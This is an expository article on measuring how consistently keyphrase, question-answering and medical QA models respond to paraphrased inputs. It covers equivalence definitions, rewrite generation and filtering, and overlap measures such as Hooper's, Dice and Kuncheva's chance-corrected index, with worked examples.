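# Output consistency of NLP models under meaning-preserving rewrites: how it is measured and what low scores show

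## What is being measured, and on which systems

Output consistency is the degree to which a language-processing system gives the same output for a text and for a rewrite that changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Researchers have measured it on systems that complete factual statements, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. They have also measured it on keyphrase prediction systems, which read a document and return a few short phrases naming its main topics. Keyphrase prediction is a convenient central case because its output is a short list, so it is easy to see which items changed.

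For *Rethinking Model Selection and Decoding for Keyphrase Generation*, Wu, Ahmad and Chang (2023) used the language model GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the titles and abstracts of 1,000 computer science papers. One paper is about plane sweep algorithms, a computational geometry technique used in chip design. In both the original abstract and the paraphrase, finding intersecting rectangles is part of the plane sweep problem, and the algorithm presented spreads easily over many processor cores. The table compares some of their wording. Its last row adds invented keyphrase lists, like those a system that copies phrases from the text might return.

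| | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "a variant of parallel plane sweep algorithm for multicore systems" | "a modified parallel plane sweep algorithm for multicore systems" |
| On the field | "parallel algorithms used in very large scale integration physical design" | "parallel algorithms for physical design in very large scale integration" |
| Keyphrases (invented) | plane sweep algorithm; rectangle intersection problem; very large scale integration physical design; design rule checking; multicore systems | plane sweep algorithm; rectangle intersection problem; physical design; design rule checking; multicore systems |

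Four of the five phrases recur. The long one is missing because the rewrite puts "physical design" before "very large scale integration", so its words no longer appear together in the same order. The paper's topic hasn't changed, but someone browsing an index under the long phrase would find the paper only if it had been indexed from the original version.

### Keyphrases, extracted and generated

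Most readers know keyphrases as the author keywords under a journal abstract. They are used mainly for indexing and search. *An Analysis of Datasets, Metrics and Models in Keyphrase Generation* (Boudin and Aizawa, 2025) also lists summarisation, question answering and tracing how research topics change over time.

A keyphrase is present if it occurs word for word in the document and absent otherwise. Boudin and Gallina (2021), in *Redefining Absent Keyphrases and their Effect on Retrieval Effectiveness*, illustrate the difference with an abstract about metasearch systems that has six author-assigned keyphrases. "Metasearch" and "search system" are present. The other four are absent, but in different ways. They call "information sharing" reordered because both words occur in the abstract, but apart from each other (they ignore word endings, so "share" counts as "sharing"). "Information retrieval"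 is mixed because only "information" occurs, and "retrieval support" is unseen because neither word does.

In a search engine, a present or reordered keyphrase gives more weight to words already in the index, while a mixed or unseen one adds words that might help a searcher find the document. Rewriting can also move a phrase from one of these categories to another. For example, the long phrase about chip design is present in the original abstract but reordered in GPT-3.5's version.

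An extractive system can return only present keyphrases, because it collects candidate phrases from the text, scores each one and keeps the top few. TF-IDF gives high scores to phrases that are frequent in the document and rare in the collection. MultipartiteRank groups similar noun phrases into topics, links each phrase to the phrases of other topics, and gives high scores to those most central in the resulting network. *Extraction of Keyphrases from Text*, an evaluation of four extractive algorithms, reported that at least a tenth of the target phrases did not appear in the input, so no extractor could match them all. The absent share was about 40 percent in the three collections of scientific abstracts that Boudin and Gallina examined.

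A generative system writes its list word by word. At each step it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, given the document and the words it has already written, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable entry, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The system also writes the separators between phrases and, in the usual set-up, determines when the list ends. Boudin and Aizawa trace the approach to a 2017 model by Rui Meng and colleagues, which could also copy words from the source text. Generative systems therefore return many present keyphrases, but unlike other systems they can also return keyphrases that don't appear in the document.

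The ability to generate keyphrases that don't appear in the text could help or hurt consistency when the wording changes. A generative system can still write "very large scale integration physical design" after a rewrite has broken the phrase up, which no extractive system can do. But a generative system usually chooses from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries, while an extractive system chooses from the few hundred words in an abstract, so there are more ways for two generated lists to differ. Houbre, Boudin and Daille (2026) compared the consistency of eight generative and two extractive systems in *Evaluating the Homogeneity of Keyphrase Prediction Models*.

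### The requirement and the score

Let f(x) be the system's output for a text x, and write x ~ x′ when x and x′ mean the same. The relation ~ is an equivalence relation: it holds between any text and itself, it holds in both directions, and if x ~ x′ and x′ ~ x″ then x ~ x″. It therefore sorts texts into classes, each containing all the ways of saying one thing. The invariance requirement is:

if x ~ x′, then f(x) = f(x′).

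A system should give the same output for every text in a class of texts with the same meaning. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) requires a model's confidence in an answer to be equal for equivalent prompts. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to facts. A model that completes "Seinfeld originally aired on" with one network should complete "Seinfeld premiered on" with the same one.

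A system that responds to meaning should answer consistently when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, argue for this from Gottlob Frege's distinction between what an expression refers to and how it presents it. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it differently. Someone who knows this will give the same facts about the planet whichever name the question uses. If a system's answers change with the name, something besides the planet has influenced them. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, also state that models that truly understand language should behave consistently.

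The argument applies only to "someone who knows this", since a person who has never learned that the two names refer to one planet may reasonably answer differently. Ohmer and colleagues address this by having the model under test write its own rewrites, reasoning that a model that can produce a paraphrase should treat the two versions as equivalent.

The converse does not hold either, because a system that ignores its input also satisfies the requirement. Elazar and colleagues include a baseline that gives the most common answer for each type of fact regardless of the question, so it is perfectly consistent by construction. An extractive keyphrase system, by contrast, can identify topics well and still fail the requirement, because it cannot return a phrase that a rewrite has broken up.

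Taken literally, the requirement is a yes-or-no test that a single failing pair refutes. It would fail a system that swaps one phrase on one document along with a system that never repeats a phrase, so it is of little use for comparing them. Real rewrites are also seldom exactly equivalent to their originals, which makes strict equality of outputs a harsh standard. Researchers therefore choose a similarity function s, running from 0 for outputs with nothing in common to 1 for identical outputs, and average it over n pairs of texts:

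C = (1/n) × [s(f(x₁), f(x₁′)) + … + s(f(xₙ), f(xₙ′))].

If s is always 0 or 1, C is the share of pairs with matching outputs. Elazar and colleagues compute this share over every pair of phrasings of a fact. Four phrasings make six pairs, so if a model answers NBC three times and ABC once, its answers match in three of the six pairs and it scores 50 percent.

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, measure consistency as the probability that a model is either right on both of two paraphrases of a problem or wrong on both. If a model gets 80 percent of a problem's paraphrases right, the probability for two paraphrases drawn independently is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement, which a direct comparison of the answers would not.

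### The protocol

Studies differ in their materials, but the procedure comes down to four steps.

1. Rewrite. Produce x′ from x. Houbre and colleagues had the model GPT-4o paraphrase abstracts and, separately, translate them into Spanish and back. Elazar and colleagues relied on experts, who collected phrasings from existing resources and added their own.
2. Check. Discard rewrites that changed the meaning, using automatic filters or human judges. Careful instructions do not make this step unnecessary. Wu and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to preserve the information perfectly, and in one abstract it still turned "proposes techniques" into "presents a novel approach", a claim of novelty that the original does not make.
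3. Run. Give x and x′ to the same system separately, with the same settings, including the decoding rule and any fixed number of phrases.
4. Compare. Apply s to each pair of outputs and average. Exact match will do for yes-or-no answers in one language. For keyphrases a common choice is Hooper's measure, the number of phrases common to both lists divided by the number of distinct phrases in either.

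Step 4 compares two outputs of the same system. This comparison needs no reference set (the keyphrases or answers that human annotators assigned), so it can be used on unannotated documents.

### Accuracy, repeatability and homogeneity

Accuracy, unlike consistency, is measured against a reference set. In a review of 52 papers, Boudin and Aizawa found that keyphrase researchers usually test for exact matches with a single list per document. In an example from Ohmer and colleagues, a model answers a question with "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German. The correct answer is Rabat, so the model is consistent but wrong. A system can also be accurate but inconsistent. Suppose annotators gave a paper six keyphrases, and a system returns three of them for the abstract and the other three for the rewrite. Each list contains half the reference set and no errors, so the two are equally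 accurate, but they have no phrase in common.

Repeatability is the degree to which a system gives the same output when it receives the identical text again. A system can be perfectly repeatable without being perfectly consistent. For example, TF-IDF involves no chance, so if the document collection stays the same, it will return the same phrases for the plane sweep abstract every time, but it may still lose one of them when the abstract is reworded.

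A generative system that samples can return different lists for the same abstract. Part of any difference between f(x) and f(x′) then comes from the sampling. To isolate the effect of the rewording, a researcher first has to measure how much the lists vary when the abstract is unchanged. Matta and colleagues encountered this problem when they estimated confidence scores from repeated sampling. The scores differed between paraphrased prompts, which they attribute to sampling answers for each prompt independently.

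Houbre, Boudin and Daille use "homogeneity" to mean assigning the same keyphrase to the same concept in different documents. Suppose a system labels one paper "keyphrase generation" and another paper on the same subject "keyphrase prediction", and gives each paper's rewrite the same label as the original. The system is fully consistent but not homogeneous, because it has given one concept two names. The two notions overlap in practice because Houbre and colleagues treat a rewrite as a second document and use pairs of originals and rewrites as one of their tests of homogeneity. Their other test uses pairs of separate papers whose author-assigned keyphrases overlap by at least half, and homogeneity differs from consistency only in this test.

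The measures are older than the systems and come from twentieth-century library research on how far human indexers agree when they assign terms to the same document. Leonard (1977) reviewed that work in *Inter-indexer consistency studies, 1954-1975*. Some of the studies also checked indexers against themselves. In *A study of indexer consistency* (Hurwitz, 1969), indexers re-indexed chapters of a book four to six months after they had first indexed it, which tests the repeatability of a person instead of a program. Houbre and colleagues took two measures from this literature, Hooper's and Rodgers', and applied both to the keyphrase system as if it were an indexer. Rodgers' measure counts single words instead of whole phrases.

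## When two versions of a document mean the same

The invariance requirement applies only to pairs that mean the same, so someone has to decide which pairs do. If a rewrite changes the meaning, a system that returns a different output may be working correctly. Researchers use several definitions of equivalence, and a pair sometimes meets one definition but not another.

The strictest definition of equivalence between two texts is mutual entailment, which requires each text to entail the other. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second.

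Task equivalence requires only that both texts carry the information the task needs. Srikanth and colleagues use a version of it for problems where a system judges whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. A "label-preserving paraphrase" of the sentence must keep the correct answer, must not contradict the rest of the problem and must fit the same situation. In one problem, a man stands in front of a grocery cashier, and the hypothesis is that he is smiling. "The man got a discount" makes that more likely. "The man saved 10% with a coupon" does too, so it counts as a paraphrase even though the original mentions neither a coupon nor a percentage.

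Under reader equivalence, two texts are the same if a competent reader would give the same output for both. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) approximates this by asking a language model whether two questions are interchangeable and can be answered in the same way. For keyphrases, the reader would be a trained indexer, and indexers may disagree about whether two texts are the same.

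### Hard cases

The table applies the definitions to four changes in a scientific abstract, taking indexing as the task.

| Change | Mutual entailment | Same information for indexing | Same keyphrases from a competent indexer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plane sweep algorithm" becomes "scanning method" | No | No | Only if the indexer recognises the technique |
| The main conclusion moves to the first sentence | Yes | Yes | Probably, perhaps in a different order |
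| "Increased weakly" becomes "increased" | No | Yes | Yes |
| A new title omits "plane sweep" but the abstract stays the same | Yes | Yes | Depends on how much the indexer relies on titles |

"Plane sweep algorithm" entails "scanning method", but not the reverse, because not every scanning method is a plane sweep. A specialist could still have identified the technique from the rest of the abstract and assigned the usual term, but other indexers would have missed it.

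Language models make the changes in the second and third rows without being asked to. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, found one rewrite that moved the conclusion to the opening and another that dropped "weakly" from a reported increase. Moving a sentence doesn't change what it asserts, though it could reasonably change which keyphrase comes first. Dropping "weakly" makes the claim stronger but doesn't change the paper's topic. The versions with and without "weakly" would not be equivalent for a system that answers questions about the size of the effect.

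The title matters because some systems give it extra weight. TG-Net, one of the generative systems that Houbre and colleagues tested, does this by matching parts of the title to the rest of the text. With a new title, it might drop "plane sweep algorithm" even though the abstract still discusses it. That is a fault if the title is just more text, but not if it is the author's statement of what matters most. For keyphrase prediction, mutual entailment is therefore too strict about qualifiers and perhaps too lenient about titles.

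### Making rewrites

Synonym substitution replaces individual words and keeps the sentence structure. It gives the researcher close control, but technical terms seldom have exact synonyms. Back-translation translates the text into another language and back, which changes the wording because most sentences have several acceptable translations. Houbre and colleagues used Spanish as the intermediate language because they expected GPT-4o to have seen more English and Spanish than any other languages. A language model can also paraphrase the text directly.

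Instructions in the prompt can influence how a model paraphrases a text. Faghih and colleagues added a randomly chosen tip to each prompt, such as to reorder the clauses, or asked for a tone such as polite or casual. Nakajima and Mizuno had models compress each abstract into bullet points and then write a new abstract from the points alone. This changes the wording a great deal, but loses any detail missing from the bullet points.

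### Checking them

Length limits are the easiest check to apply. Houbre and colleagues discarded any rewrite more than 10 percent shorter or longer than its original, since it may have lost or added information. They also required every keyphrase present in the original to appear in the rewrite, even if its words were scattered. This second filter tests task equivalence, because it checks for the topics that the indexers named but not for qualifiers. Only 280 of 1,000 rewrites passed both filters.

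An entailment classifier takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers run it in both directions and keep the pair if both entailment probabilities are high enough. This check can catch changes in meaning that embedding similarity misses. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Neither "patient has chest pain" nor "patient denies chest pain" entails the other, but the two may score as similar because they share a subject, as Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*.

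A language model can also act as judge, but it tends to miss small changes inside large rewrites. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as "often" becoming "always". Four models judged each passage twice, once with only that change and once with the surrounding text also reworded. They should have rejected both versions. One, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages with only the planted change and 60 of 77 reworded ones. Across the four judges, rewording raised the rate of wrong approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points. Telling the judges to check every qualification, frequency word and causal claim cut the rate by 24 to 76 points. Kaliutau did not test whether the same checklist makes judges reject sound paraphrases.

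Human annotators are the usual standard for these automatic checks. They agreed with the filters of Faghih and colleagues on 92 to 98 percent of question pairs, but annotators can disagree with each other about finer distinctions. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 129 people which of two texts expressed more certainty. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

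### Word error rate and ROUGE-1

Two further measures show how much of the wording a rewrite changed. Word error rate, which comes from speech recognition, is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, divided by the number of words in the original. ROUGE-1, in the form that Houbre and colleagues use, is the share of the original's words that also occur in the rewrite. Take this invented pair:

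- Original: "we present a parallel algorithm that finds intersecting rectangles quickly"
- Rewrite: "we describe a parallel algorithm that quickly finds overlapping rectangles"

Each sentence has ten words. Turning the original into the rewrite takes two substitutions ("describe" for "present" and "overlapping" for "intersecting"), plus an insertion and a deletion to move "quickly". These four edits give a word error rate of 40 percent. Eight of the original's ten words appear in the rewrite, so ROUGE-1 is 80 percent. Moving a word counts as two edits in the word error rate but doesn't affect ROUGE-1.

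A good rewrite should have both a high word error rate and a high ROUGE-1 score. If the word error rate is close to zero, the two texts are almost identical, and even a system that depends on exact wording will probably return the same output for both. If ROUGE-1 is very low, the rewrite may have left out content. The rewrites that Houbre and colleagues kept averaged 45 percent for word error rate and 66 percent for ROUGE-1.

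Neither measure tests meaning. Replacing "present" with "describe" lowers ROUGE-1 as much as deleting "present" would, although the sentence keeps almost all of its meaning. Inserting "never" before "finds" in the original reverses the claim, but gives a word error rate of only 10 percent and a ROUGE-1 of 100 percent.

### A verified set of clinical questions

Alkaeed and colleagues combined several of these checks. They took 200 multiple-choice medical questions from two datasets and had GPT-4o-mini write ten variants of each, one for each type of change, such as expanding abbreviations, switching between clinical and everyday language, reordering the syntax or reframing the question. The answer options stayed the same.

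1. Three entailment classifiers compared each of the 2,000 variants with its original in both directions. A variant passed if at least two classifiers gave entailment a probability of 0.85 or more each way, and 1,776 did.
2. Two language models and a clinician, who did not see the models' verdicts, reviewed those variants separately. The models rejected 23.
3. The clinician looked again at the 23, reinstated 8 and confirmed the rejection of 15, which left 1,761.

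The study then tested 16 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, some general and some trained further on medical text. To avoid random variation from sampling, it counted the option to which the model gave the highest probability as the answer. Depending on the model and dataset, 7 to 17 percent of variants changed the answer on average. For 15 to 37 percent of questions, at least one variant changed whether the answer was correct. Medical training made no consistent difference. Part of the instability came from compressing the models to save memory. In one dataset, LLaMA 3.1 8B changed its answer on 7 percent of variants when compressed and 3 percent at full precision.

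Drift in meaning is unlikely to account for these results. The clinician rejected fewer than 1 percent of the variants that the classifiers had passed. Even if the clinician missed as many bad variants as that, they would be too few to explain changed answers on 7 percent of variants. But this relies on one clinician's judgement, and some types of change may preserve meaning less well than average. Reframing the question and moving from clinical to everyday language were among the most disruptive changes. Everyday terms can be less precise than clinical ones, so some of those changed answers may reflect a loss of information that the clinician considered harmless.

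### How often models change the meaning

Without such filtering, paraphrases often drift in meaning, at least by strict standards. Belem and colleagues had five models paraphrase 397 single-sentence scientific findings. A judge model rated between 37.5 and 64 percent of the paraphrases, depending on the paraphrasing model, as expressing more or less certainty than the original. Most of the five models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. These rates include slight shifts, on which human readers often disagree.

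Whole documents contain more details that a rewrite can lose. Nakajima and Mizuno collected 91,953 rewrites of 4,000 abstracts, produced by 23 model versions. Average embedding similarity between original and rewrite was 0.90 or higher for every version, compared with 0.11 for randomly paired abstracts. But the rewrites kept, on average, only 75 to 90 percent of the original's numbers and 70 to 87 percent of its capitalised terms, depending on the version. These figures somewhat overstate the loss, since "0.37" rewritten as "37%" counts as missing. The models also worked from bullet points, and a direct paraphrase would probably lose less. Two people who read 80 of the rewrites also noted added procedures and altered claims, such as a finding about Eurasians that became one about "Europeans and East Asians".

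Models asked for only light edits can still change a document's meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), models revised student essays on self-driving cars. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model told to correct only the grammar changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. The paper's overall measure of change uses embeddings, which also respond to style, so it does not show how many essays had their argument changed.

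Small changes also add up. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), models edited a document and then undid the edit, for example by splitting a ledger into categories and merging it again. For the three best models, the match with the original fell from 94 to 97 percent after one round trip to 72 to 81 percent after ten. These tasks are harder than paraphrasing, but Belem and colleagues saw the same pattern in paraphrases of medical sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. A chain of acceptable rewrites can therefore end in an unacceptable one, which means that "close enough in meaning" is not an equivalence relation. Each rewrite has to be compared with the original rather than with the previous version.

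### What drift does to a score

None of these studies gives the share of whole-document paraphrases that a careful reader would reject, but the effect of any assumed share is easy to work out. Suppose a share d of the pairs is not equivalent. If the equivalent pairs have a mean score of a and the others a mean of b, the overall mean is:

C = (1 − d) × a + d × b.

If 6 percent of pairs are not equivalent, a = 0.60 and b = 0.30, the score is 0.94 × 0.60 + 0.06 × 0.30 = 0.582. Drift has lowered it from 0.60 to 0.58. Drift could fully explain a score of 0.58 only if the system were perfectly consistent on the equivalent pairs (a = 1). With b still at 0.30, about 60 percent of the pairs would then have to be non-equivalent. Even if those pairs had no output in common (b = 0), 42 percent would have to be non-equivalent.

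Shares that large are possible under a strict definition, because models often change how certain a claim sounds. Whether they matter depends on the task. A system that reports how well supported a finding is should change its output when "may" becomes "is", so drift could explain its low score. A keyphrase system has little reason to change its output, because the topic is the same. Drift lowers its score only when the rewrite loses or replaces a topic.

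Drift in meaning is a more serious rival explanation when inconsistency is rare. Faghih and colleagues measured how often a model's answer to a mathematics problem differed from its most common answer across paraphrases. They then tightened the filter by requiring a second judge, GPT-5, to agree that each paraphrase was equivalent. GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell from 2.66 to 1.35 percent, so poor paraphrases may have caused about half of its apparent inconsistency, although the difference is only a dozen or so problems out of roughly a thousand. LLaMA-3 8B's rate barely changed, from 13.68 to 13.10 percent.

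Small gaps between systems call for the same caution. If 6 percent of pairs have drifted in meaning, drift alone can produce a gap of up to 0.06 between two systems' scores. The gap reaches 0.06 only if one system scores 0 and the other scores 1 on every drifted pair.

Drift in meaning can also make a consistency score too high. Suppose a rewrite changes "the effect may persist" to "the effect will persist", and a system answers "yes" both times when asked whether persistence is certain. The pair counts as fully consistent, although the system should have changed its answer.

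## Measuring how many output items two versions share

The simplest way to compare the keyphrases a system returns for a text and for its rewrite is to count the phrases that appear in both lists. Researchers then divide this count by some measure of the lists' size, so that results from long and short lists can be averaged together. They use different divisors, and the choice can change the score a great deal.

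The count also depends on the rule for treating two phrases as the same. Iivonen (1993), in *Johdonmukaisuuden laskeminen tiedon tallennuksen ja haun tutkimuksessa*, a Finnish review of consistency formulas, compares terms character by character, so a singular and its plural are different terms. The review does this because in many search systems a one-character difference changes the search results. Keyphrase researchers usually strip word endings first, so singular and plural match.

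### Four measures

Let a and b be the numbers of phrases in the two lists, and c the number of phrases they have in common. Houbre and colleagues illustrate their measures with these two lists:

- natural language processing; homogeneity evaluation; keyphrase generation
- natural language processing; homogeneity evaluation; text generation

Here a = 3, b = 3 and c = 2, so the two lists contain four distinct phrases in total. Each list has seven distinct words, and six of these are in both lists, so there are eight distinct words in total.

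| Measure | Formula | Score on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hooper's | c / (a + b − c) | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Rodgers' | The same, counting distinct words instead of phrases | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Dice coefficient | 2c / (a + b) | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Overlap coefficient | c / (the smaller of a and b) | 2/3 = 0.67 |

The denominator in Hooper's measure, a + b − c, is the number of distinct phrases across the two lists. The c is subtracted because a + b counts each common phrase twice. The Dice coefficient divides c by the average length of the lists, and the overlap coefficient divides it by the length of the shorter list.

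Houbre and colleagues define both of their measures as in the table, but they describe the example as 2 keyphrases out of 3 and 6 words out of 7. Those fractions, 0.67 and 0.86, divide by the length of one list. Their published scores presumably follow the definition, so a reader who goes by the example will misread them as shares of one list.

The names also vary between fields. Hooper's measure is the Jaccard index, and library researchers call the Dice coefficient for two indexers Rolling's formula. According to Iivonen, Robert Hooper based his 1965 formula on one Dorothy Rodgers presented in 1961, and some authors credit both with a single formula for whole terms. A "Rodgers" score in an older indexing study may therefore be based on whole terms rather than words.

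### Phrases or words

Houbre and colleagues call Rodgers' measure the more permissive of the two, and it usually is. In the plane sweep example at the start, the rewrite shortened "very large scale integration physical design" to "physical design" and left the other four phrases unchanged. Hooper's measure counts the shortened phrase as a mismatch, so the lists share 4 of their 6 distinct phrases and score 0.67. Rodgers' measure gives 0.75 because the lists share 12 of their 16 distinct words.

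Rodgers' measure can also be lower than Hooper's, when the shared phrases are short and the others are long. Suppose one list is "algorithms; very large scale integration" and the other is "algorithms; plane sweep". They share one of three distinct phrases but only one of seven distinct words, so Hooper's measure gives 0.33 and Rodgers' gives 0.14.

More seriously, counting words ignores which words belong together. The lists "social network; neural model" and "neural network; social model" share no phrases and describe different subjects, yet they score 1 on Rodgers' measure because they use the same four words.

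Some indexing studies compare whole terms but give partial credit for near matches. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva (2011), in *Evaluation of controlled vocabularies by inter-indexer consistency*, count half a match when one term is a more specific version of the other, such as "librarians" and "reference librarians". In their worked example, one indexer assigns three terms and another assigns four. Both assign "librarianship", and "biomedical journals" half matches "scientific journals", which gives 1.5 matches. The score is 1.5/(3 + 4 − 1.5) = 0.27, compared with 1/(3 + 4 − 1) = 0.17 when only exact matches count.

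Giving credit for partial matches can more than double a consistency score. Tonta (1991), in *A Study of Indexing Consistency Between Library of Congress and British Library Catalogers*, applied Hooper's formula to the subject headings the two libraries gave the same 82 books. Average consistency was 16 percent for exact matches and 36 percent for partial matches. Neither partial credit for specific terms nor counting words helps with synonyms that look nothing alike, because matching them requires comparing meanings.

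### Reading the scale

In the example above, two thirds of each list recurred, though the Hooper score of 0.50 could be misread as meaning that half did. The table shows the difference between the score and the share that recurred for two lists of five phrases.

| Phrases in common | Hooper's measure | Dice coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
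| 1 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the lists are equally long, the Dice coefficient is the share of each list that also appears in the other. Hooper's measure is lower because it counts each replacement twice, once for the phrase that disappeared and once for the phrase that took its place. It also falls unevenly as more phrases are replaced. With five phrases in each list, the first replacement lowers it by 0.33, while replacing the last remaining common phrase lowers it by only 0.11.

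For any single pair of lists, a Hooper score J converts exactly to a Dice score D. The combined length a + b equals the number of distinct phrases plus c. Dividing the top and bottom of 2c/(a + b) by the number of distinct phrases therefore gives:

D = 2J / (1 + J).

A score of J = 0.50 becomes D = 1/1.5 = 0.67. D can never be lower than J, so the formula can also help check published figures. In one of Iivonen's examples, an indexer assigns three terms to a book on one occasion and two on another, with one in common. The article reports 25 percent by Hooper's formula (J) and 20 percent by Rolling's (D). The calculation of D left out the factor of 2, and the correct figure is 40 percent.

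The difference in scale also affects which pairs of papers researchers select. Houbre and colleagues required their pairs of separate papers to overlap by at least half, measured as a Hooper score of 0.50. Two papers with five keyphrases each need four in common to pass, since three give only 0.43. An earlier study by the same group divided the number of shared keyphrases by the length of the longer list and required 60 percent, which three out of five would satisfy. The newer threshold is considerably stricter for lists of equal length, although Houbre and colleagues describe the two definitions as close.

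### Averages

The conversion formula is exact for single pairs but not for averages. Leininger (2000), in *Interindexer consistency in PsychINFO*, studied 60 records that the psychology database PsycINFO had indexed twice by mistake. For one group of routine labels, average consistency was 66.24 percent by Hooper's formula and 77.17 percent by Rolling's. Converting the Hooper average would have given 79.7 percent.

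The gap arises because pairs vary in how much they share. The two measures differ only on partial matches, since a pair with identical lists scores 1 on both and a pair with nothing in common scores 0 on both. Sievert and Andrews (1991), in *Indexing consistency in Information Science Abstracts*, found hardly any partial matches in a database that allowed two or three terms per document from a very small vocabulary. Almost half of the duplicate entries matched completely and almost half did not match at all, so an average of about 0.5 describes almost none of the documents.

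The best result that Houbre and colleagues obtained on rewrites was a Hooper score of 57.6 percent. They take it to mean that slightly more than half of the keyphrases predicted for a pair are the same, which is correct as a share of the distinct phrases in the two lists combined. The average Dice score for the same predictions could be anywhere from 57.6 percent, if every pair matched completely or not at all, to 73 percent, if every pair scored the same.

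The choice between Hooper's measure and Dice can change which of two systems looks more consistent. Suppose system X returns identical lists for half of its pairs and completely different lists for the rest, while system Y returns two five-phrase lists that share three phrases for every pair. X averages 0.50 on both measures, while Y averages 0.43 on Hooper's and 0.60 on Dice, so the two measures rank the systems in opposite order. A small lead in average Hooper scores is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the scores are distributed.

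When a document has several rewrites and the score is a mean over all pairs of outputs, one unusual output has a large effect because it is in many of the pairs. In Iivonen's main example, three indexers average 31.1 percent on a book about labour disputes. Adding a fourth who has no term in common with the others halves the average to 15.6 percent. An unusual output has an even larger effect on Rolling's simple formula for groups, which counts only the terms that everyone used. If nine of ten indexers assign identical terms and the tenth uses none of them, the score is zero, the same as if no two indexers had agreed on any term.

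### Lists of different lengths

Suppose a system returns eight phrases for an abstract and four for its rewrite, and all four are among the original eight. Hooper's measure gives only 4/8 = 0.50, because the score cannot exceed the length of the shorter list divided by the length of the longer one. The Dice coefficient has a higher maximum for these lengths, 8/12 = 0.67, and the overlap coefficient gives 4/4 = 1.

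Iivonen considers this a weakness of Hooper's formula and recommends looking at each list separately. In the labour disputes example, one indexer used five terms and another used three of the same five, so Hooper's measure gives 60 percent. The one-way shares are more informative because they show that 60 percent of the first indexer's terms appear in the second list, while all of the second indexer's terms appear in the first. For a text and its rewrite, these shares distinguish phrases the system dropped from phrases it added.

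The overlap coefficient is the larger of the two one-way shares, so it can be high even when most of the items are lost. If a system returned ten phrases for the original and only one of them for the rewrite, the overlap coefficient would be 1, while Hooper's measure would be 0.10. Whether a change in output length should lower the score depends on the use. Losing four of eight entries is a real inconsistency for someone building an index, but it may matter less to someone asking whether a rewrite makes the system pick different topics.

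List length also complicates comparisons between extractive and generative systems. Houbre and colleagues set both of their extractors to return five phrases, because the papers used to train the generators have about five keyphrases on average. Most of the generators had no fixed list length. If a generator returns four phrases for an abstract and six for the rewrite, its Hooper score for that pair cannot exceed 0.67. The extractors don't have this limit because their lists are always the same length.

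That lowers the generators' scores, but a fixed length may lower the extractors' scores too. An extractor that finds only three strong candidates still has to return two more, and small changes in wording could easily change which weak candidates it picks. The list lengths would show how much the ceiling lowered the generators' scores, but measuring the effect of the fixed length would take a second run of the extractors with a different limit.

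### Agreement by chance

Two lists can share phrases even if the system chooses them at random, and the expected number depends on the size of the candidate pool. If a system picks k items at random from a pool of n, then picks k again from the same pool, each item in the second list has a probability of k/n of being in the first, so the expected number in common is k²/n. With five items per list, that is 2.5 for a pool of ten and 0.25 for a pool of a hundred. The average Hooper scores are about 0.35 and 0.03, respectively.

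Researchers have dealt with this problem for years in feature selection, the step in which an algorithm chooses which variables a predictive model should use, such as which word frequencies help to identify spam. An algorithm is stable if it selects much the same variables when the training data change slightly. The algorithm's output is a set of items from a known pool, so the same measures apply.

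The usual correction subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales the result so that identical lists still score 1. For two lists of k items with r in common, Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, defines:

K = (r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n) = (rn − k²) / (k(n − k)).

In Kuncheva's example, two runs each select three of ten features and agree on two of them. The index is (2 × 10 − 9)/(3 × 7) = 11/21, or 0.52. Random selections score zero on average, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. The next table gives the index for lists of five.

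| Items in common | Hooper's measure | K, pool of 10 | K, pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.05 |

Sharing three items out of five is barely better than chance when the items are chosen from ten, but it is substantial agreement when they are chosen from a hundred. Kuncheva compared random orderings of ten features, taking the first k from each. The Jaccard score rose with k, while her index, which corrects for chance, stayed near zero. The Jaccard score rises because larger selections from the same ten features tend to overlap more by chance. Any two selections of nine, for example, share at least eight features, so their score is at least 0.80.

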